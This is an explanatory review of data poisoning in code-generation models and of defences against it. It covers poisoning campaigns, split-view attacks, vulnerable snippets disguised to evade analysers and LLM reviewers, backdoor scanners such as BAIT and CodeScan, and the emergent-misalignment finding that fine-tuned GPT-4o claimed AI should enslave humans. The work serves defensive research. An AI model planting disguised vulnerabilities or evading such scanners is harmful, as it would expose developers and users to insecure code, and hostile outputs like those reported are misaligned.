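Poison Fountain, the campaign that leads AI crawlers to faulty code, is the closest thing to a public attempt to plant flawed code in training data. According to Futurism, it started in January 2026, and a source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that research on the practicality of poisoning inspired the project. Neither account shows that a developer trained on the code or that a model changed. Any poisoning would also be indiscriminate rather than aimed at a particular vulnerability.

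According to the security company Lakera, researchers documented in January 2025 that hidden prompts in the code comments of a GitHub repository had poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on it. Lakera is summarizing other people's work, so the claim needs confirmation. The planted material was also hidden instructions, which a text search might find, rather than ordinary code with a vulnerability.

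There is better evidence that planted text reaches training corpora. The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 of the network's English-language items in the archive, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects the items to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but their presence in the archive doesn't show that they will.

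Some widely shared examples of data poisoning probably don't involve training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a false article about journalists and hot-dog-eating contests. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Developers don't normally retrain a large model that quickly, so the chatbots more likely found the page through a live web search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an AI search summary repeated a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

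None of these reports documents a code generator that wrote more vulnerable code because someone planted ordinary-looking examples in its training data, though it may have happened. Vectra AI, a security company, says in its guide *Data poisoning* that the analyst and survey sources it checked contain no figure for how often poisoning occurs. If an attacker planted common flaws in their usual form, the resulting model would look like one that had learned insecure patterns from public code.

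### Evidence from outside the code

DFRLab could count the Pravda items because it knew which websites to look for. A defender who knows an attacker's repositories or accounts can likewise remove poisoned code by its source, including samples that no analyser flags. Usually the defender doesn't know them and has to judge sources by reputation. A high star count is weak evidence of good faith, since stars are easy to fake. Restricting a dataset to long-established projects would make it harder to plant poisoned code, but it would also exclude much useful code and keep those projects' accidental flaws.

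A trustworthy source can also change after someone has checked it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe "split-view poisoning", which exploits datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The people who compile the list see one version of a page, and those who download the data later receive another. The researchers estimated that this attack and a second one could poison ten popular datasets. Compilers can guard against such changes by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This does not help if the file was already poisoned when they listed it.

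A defender can detect an attack by counting how often a flaw appears, even without knowing which accounts the attacker used. In the corpus of a million samples, a defender who expects 150 samples that turn off certificate checks would find 400. If programmers made this mistake independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 25. But programmers copy from one another, so one popular tutorial could produce the same increase. Yan and colleagues note that harmless code is also naturally repetitive. The defender also needs a reliable baseline, perhaps from a copy of the corpus made before the suspected attack. Even then, the defender can't tell from the count which 250 of the 400 samples an attacker planted.

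Signs of coordination could help distinguish planted flaws from ordinary ones. A group of new accounts that publish the same flaw in the same week is more suspicious than the same number of old accounts that published it over ten years. But students taking the same course may also upload nearly identical solutions, with the same mistake, in the same week.

Near-duplicates offer a more direct comparison. If an attacker copied a public program and changed only the security settings, the original may still be in the corpus. Search tools often look for such copies by comparing short overlapping runs of tokens. In a 50-token snippet, two changed tokens can affect ten of the 46 five-token runs if they are far enough apart that no run contains both. The two versions then share 36 of 56 distinct runs, or 64%, so a search that reports only matches above 80% would miss the pair. In a 500-token file,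 the same two changes would leave 96% of the runs in common.

Once the defender has found both versions, the difference between them is the flaw. The same kind of difference appears when a maintainer repairs an accidental vulnerability and old copies survive in other repositories. The project's history may show which version came first, although authors can set the dates of their own changes. Someone cleaning the data doesn't need to know which came first. Developers often delete near-duplicates anyway, and comparing the versions before deleting any would let them keep the secure one.

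## Language models as code reviewers and audits of the trained model

A pattern rule recognises only the forms of a flaw that its author anticipated. A large language model can assess what a snippet does, so it might recognise vulnerable code that an attacker has rewritten to get past the rules. Language models can also help audit a trained code generator by checking whether it keeps producing the same flaw.

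### Finding disguised vulnerabilities

Yan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 300 vulnerable Python snippets, 20 for each of 15 weaknesses. They used GPT-4 to rewrite half of the snippets to evade static analysers, and disguised the other half further to evade GPT-4 as well. They either asked an open question, which let the model report up to three vulnerabilities, or asked whether the snippet contained one named vulnerability. The table shows how often each model found the vulnerability.

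| Model | Hidden from analysers: open | Hidden from analysers: named | Hidden from GPT-4: open | Hidden from GPT-4: named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-4's 12% is low because the researchers designed those snippets to evade detection by it. The other two rows show that a disguise made against one model may fail against its successors. But attackers can also use newer models. When the researchers used GPT-5 to disguise one snippet, the later GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified what the code did but reported no vulnerability. GPT-5 mini reported a vulnerability, but the researchers counted it as the wrong one. A filter that deletes every sample GPT-5 mini flags would still have removed the snippet.

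Detection rates were also below average for some flaws. When asked the open question, GPT-5.4 found only three of the first set's ten snippets that accept network connections on every interface, and six of the second set's ten that turn off certificate checks.

All 300 snippets are vulnerable, so the benchmark measures recall and can't measure false alarms.

### How much secure code the reviewers flag

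Other experiments in 2026 included harmless code. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models the same 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Their figures imply that 78 functions were vulnerable and 72 harmless. A detection counted only if the model named the right CWE. The last column, calculated from the rates in the other two, gives the expected precision if 5% of a dataset were poisoned and those rates stayed the same.

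| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 5% poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 9% |

The models found most of the flaws, but even the best one flagged about one harmless function in seven. In the Python tests, Codex 5.3 found more of the flaws than Semgrep, with a similar rate of false alarms, though the test sets differ.

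These figures warrant some caution because Dahiya and colleagues work for a company whose own security model had the lowest false positive rate in their test, 9.7%. They also ran GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode, which may explain its low recall. False alarms were worst in C, where four of the six models flagged nearly everything, so the rates for Python alone could be lower.

Some of the false alarms may occur because a model reacts to code that merely looks risky. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 vulnerable samples and their repaired versions, and asked for a verdict and the cause of any flaw. They used GPT-5 to compare the stated causes with the documented ones. Human experts checked 400 of these comparisons and found that about 95% were accurate. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly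 called a C function vulnerable but blamed a harmless call to `sprintf` and praised the `strncpy` call that contained the real flaw.

A filter would delete that function regardless of why the model flagged it. But a model that flags the function because of the `sprintf` call will probably also flag the secure version, in which a programmer has repaired the `strncpy` call.

Verdicts can also vary between similar pieces of code. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* describes a Python application with five similar SQL injection vulnerabilities. The paper's tool found four but missed the fifth because its language model did not flag `db.query` as a dangerous operation there, although it had done so elsewhere.

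Giving a model access to a whole project doesn't solve the problem. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code had the highest recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The researchers then ran agents, specialised detectors and ordinary static analysers on 24 active projects. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false, though that rate covers all the tools, not just language models. Missing context from other functions caused 861 of the false alarms, and a short training snippet provides even less context.

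Openly available models have also done poorly on Python. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran three of them on 224 files. A substantial share of their reports were false, and the paper concludes that even the best model is unsuitable for practical use.

When a language model filters short snippets, the loss of secure data is a bigger problem than the price. Yan and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 mini costs about $0.0001 per check, or $100 for a million snippets. At Codex 5.3's false positive rate, a filter would delete about 150,000 secure samples from a clean dataset of a million.

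None of these experiments tested a reviewer on a poisoned training set that also included secure code for the same kinds of request, and Improta's comparison of detectors didn't include a language model. Such a test could use the 375 descriptions in Improta's dataset that have both a secure and a vulnerable version.

### Why a scanner for chatbots fails on code

Someone who has only the finished model can't filter its training data but can look for signs of poison in its answers. The BAIT scanner does this for backdoored language models. Once such a model has written the first token of a planted answer, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT's developers explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that, under certain assumptions, the expected probability of each later token stays above a lower limit.

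BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and examines how the model continues. The first token of the planted answer should lead to the same continuation on every prompt, while most other tokens should lead to continuations that differ between prompts. BAIT measures this with a "Q-Score", the probability, averaged over all the prompts, that the model gives each token of a sequence after the preceding tokens. Yan and colleagues flagged a model when the score exceeded 0.85.

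This approach produces both false negatives and false positives on code. Poisoned answers can contain the same flaw with different file and variable names, so their tokens don't match and the score falls. Ordinary code can also be very repetitive. After the token `month`, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt, which gives harmless code a high score. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models, it recovered the planted code in only 36.

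A scanner for planted coding flaws also has to start from prompts about the subject the attacker targeted, so the defender must already know what to look for.

### How CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to compare the structure of the answers instead of their exact tokens. The scan has five steps:

1. Choose a weakness and collect about 20 clean prompts for it. Each is the beginning of a program, cut off just before the security-sensitive code, and an unpoisoned model should continue it securely.
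2. Add one candidate token to all the prompts and let the model write up to 60 more tokens for each.
3. Convert the answers to syntax trees line by line, replace details such as variable names and constants with placeholders, and group answers that have the same structure.
4. If one structure dominates, reconstruct the code that its answers share. For each part of the code, such as a function's arguments, use the most common version.
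5. Ask a language model whether this code contains the chosen weakness. If it does, flag the generator as poisoned. Otherwise, repeat the process with the next token.

To decide whether a structure dominates in step 3, CodeScan looks at the sizes of the groups. It keeps the largest group if it has more than five answers and is at least twice as large as the second. If no group meets that test, it computes the entropy

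H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With K groups, H is highest at log₂ K, when all the groups are the same size. If H is above 85% of this maximum, the answers are too varied and the comparison stops at that line. Otherwise, CodeScan keeps the two largest groups and continues.

For example, 20 answers might split into groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3. The largest group is less than twice the size of the second, and H is 1.93, or 96% of its maximum of 2, so the comparison stops. With groups of 12, 4 and 4, CodeScan would keep the group of 12.

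The reconstruction in step 4 matters because a single argument can determine whether code is secure. A `requests.get()` call with an argument that turns off certificate checks can end up in the same group as a call without that argument, and the vote shows which version is typical.

### Results on triggerless models

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 84 were poisoned models with about seven billion weights, and half of those had no trigger. Another 27 were clean models of the same size, and six were larger models with backdoors. The weaknesses were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and programs that accept connections on every network interface.

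For the 84 smaller poisoned models, pooling those with and without a trigger, the F1 scores for the three weaknesses were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98. For the triggerless models alone, F1 was 1.00 in eight of the nine combinations of model and weakness and 0.86 in the other. The scores don't include clean models, so a "false positive" here is a poisoned model for which the scanner reported the wrong code.

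Converting the published scores into counts makes them easier to compare. In "Vulnerability check only", the researchers skipped CodeScan's grouping and had GPT-5 mini read all the answers. In "BAIT with check", GPT-5 mini also had to find the weakness in BAIT's result.

| Method | Planted flaw found, 42 triggerless models | False alarms, 27 scans of clean models | Average time, poisoned models |
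|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAIT | 5 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with check | 9 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check only | 38 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 41 | 2 | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 42 triggerless models and recovered the planted flaw in 41. The vulnerability check found nearly as many without the grouping, so most of the detection seems to come from GPT-5 mini. The grouping mainly saves time by giving GPT-5 mini less code to read.

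CodeScan also detected poisoning at rates too low for the attack to work reliably. In the experiment that varied CodeLlama's poisoning rate, CodeScan recovered the triggerless flaw even when the model rarely wrote it in response to an ordinary prompt. The researchers gave CodeScan the correct first token in this test, but a defender would have to search the vocabulary for it.

Some of the other tests are weaker evidence about triggerless poison because every model in them had a trigger. CodeScan detected the poisoning in the six larger models and in six more models with two further weaknesses. When the researchers planted three differently written versions of one flaw in the same model, CodeScan found two of them.

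### False alarms and other limits of a scan

Two false alarms in 27 scans is a rate of 7.4%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%. Each clean model also appears to have been scanned for only one weakness. If the rate were the same for every weakness and the errors were independent, scanning a clean model for all 24 weaknesses in PoisonPy would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. Those 24 scans could take up to 144 hours, because the researchers allowed six hours per scan and a scan stops early only if it finds something.

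The rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had not told GPT-5 mini to ignore the pattern `s.bind("", 0)`, which is common in tutorials. Clean models often wrote it, and it counts as one of the three weaknesses because it accepts connections on every network interface.

A warning from CodeScan helps a developer choose a safe model even though it doesn't prove an attack. The model may have learned the flaw from ordinary public code.

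The defender must also name the weakness and supply suitable prompts, so the scan would miss a weakness on an unexpected subject. The scan does not identify the poisoned samples either, and searching the training data for the recovered code would also find accidental examples of the weakness.

A model that writes a flaw only occasionally is harder to audit by reading its ordinary answers. If the flaw appears in a share p of them, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, the defender needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) is about estimating how often such rare failures occur. Its cases include Python tasks with a secure and an insecure solution, such as generating a login token with the `secrets` library or with the predictable `random` library. The models were fine-tuned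 to write the secure solution, so these tasks don't test the method on poisoned models.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training samples

Once a defender has found a vulnerable answer, influence estimates might show which training samples made it more likely. Suppose one training step on a sample z changes the model's weights by −η∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss and η is the size of the step. The loss on another pair q then changes by approximately

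−η ∇L(z)·∇L(q).

If the dot product is large and positive, training on z made q more likely. The defender could set q to the vulnerable answer and its prompt, then rank the training samples by this product.

Secure counterparts would probably rank high too, since they teach the model nearly the same code for the same kind of request. A more specific score compares the vulnerable answer q_p with a secure version q_c:

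score(z) = ∇L(z)·(∇L(q_p) − ∇L(q_c)).

The two answers have identical loss terms up to the first token that differs, so those terms cancel. The remaining terms measure whether z pushed the model towards the flaw. Accidental examples of the same flaw would still score high, because they influence the model in the same way.

This is a reason to test influence estimates on triggerless code poison, but it doesn't show that they work. Filters based on such estimates often did no better than chance on broad behaviours.

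*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) also starts from a known bad output. It groups training samples by their effect on the model's weights and tests whether the bad output persists when the model "unlearns" a group. If it does, the method treats that group as clean and continues with the rest. Shan and colleagues tested the method on image and malware classifiers, including against some triggerless attacks, but not on code generators. In a code corpus, accidental flaws could still cause the bad output after the model had unlearned all the planted ones, so the method might wrongly treat the attacker's samples as clean.

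### Naturalness and learned detectors

Some detectors look for code that seems out of place. They use a language model to compute the perplexity of a text with T tokens,

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

which is high when the text is unusual. ONION, a detector for ordinary text, removes each word in turn and flags it as a possible trigger if the perplexity drops sharply. KillBadCode does something similar with code tokens.

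Both methods are designed to find triggers, but a triggerless sample has no out-of-place word to remove. In the SSL example, deleting `CERT_NONE` would leave an unfinished assignment and make the code less natural. `False` is also as ordinary in Python as `True`. Checking naturalness might help when an attacker heavily disguises the vulnerable code, since the disguise itself may be unusual.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* describes another detector that depends on a trigger. It masks each statement and measures how much the model's confidence changes. In a backdoored sample, most of the change comes from one statement, the trigger. The researchers didn't use this detector in their own tests because it is designed to find triggers in code statements, and they had hidden theirs in the documentation text. It would be even less useful on samples that have no trigger.

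A classifier trained on examples of poison can, in principle, learn any difference in those examples. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, built one called CodeGarrison, which uses vectors from three models of code and text. It classified 93.5% of samples correctly on average over four attacks, slightly more than ONION. When they left one attack out of training and tested the classifier on it, accuracy stayed above 92% for three of the attacks but fell to 60.9% for the fourth.

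These attacks rename variables and other identifiers or insert dead code without changing what the program does. Ghannoum and Ghafari mention Cotroneo and colleagues' triggerless attack but didn't test CodeGarrison on it. To recognise that kind of poison, a classifier would have to learn to tell secure code from vulnerable code. It would then be a vulnerability detector and, like other such detectors, would raise false alarms on accidental flaws.

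A different kind of poison suggests how a classifier can fail. *Train in Vain* (2026) adds working but useless code to programs to stop others from training on them without permission. A CodeBERT classifier trained on 100,000 examples found no stable sign of this poison, and settings that raised its recall made it flag all the clean code. CodeQL gave the same alerts for clean and poisoned programs, as expected, because the added code isn't meant to be vulnerable.

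### Whether insecure code changes other behaviour

If training on vulnerable code also changed how a model behaves outside programming, a defender could look for poison without specifying which vulnerability to look for. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found such an effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

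Their controls show that the effect depends on more than learning to write code. A model trained on secure code didn't develop this behaviour. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers, but with the requests rewritten to ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reuses the secure and insecure datasets to study a way of suppressing such effects. During training, the researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model shows it less when the instruction is absent. They separately check whether the model still writes insecure code, using 100 held-out requests from the original experiment and 200 tasks from two other programming collections. This check matters for detection because a model could behave normally in conversation and still write vulnerable code.

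Poisoning is hard to detect mainly because an attacker may need to poison only a few samples. All 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' examples were insecure, but Cotroneo and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned samples in a training set of about 690. The rest of that set was secure code, like the control data that didn't produce hostile answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment.
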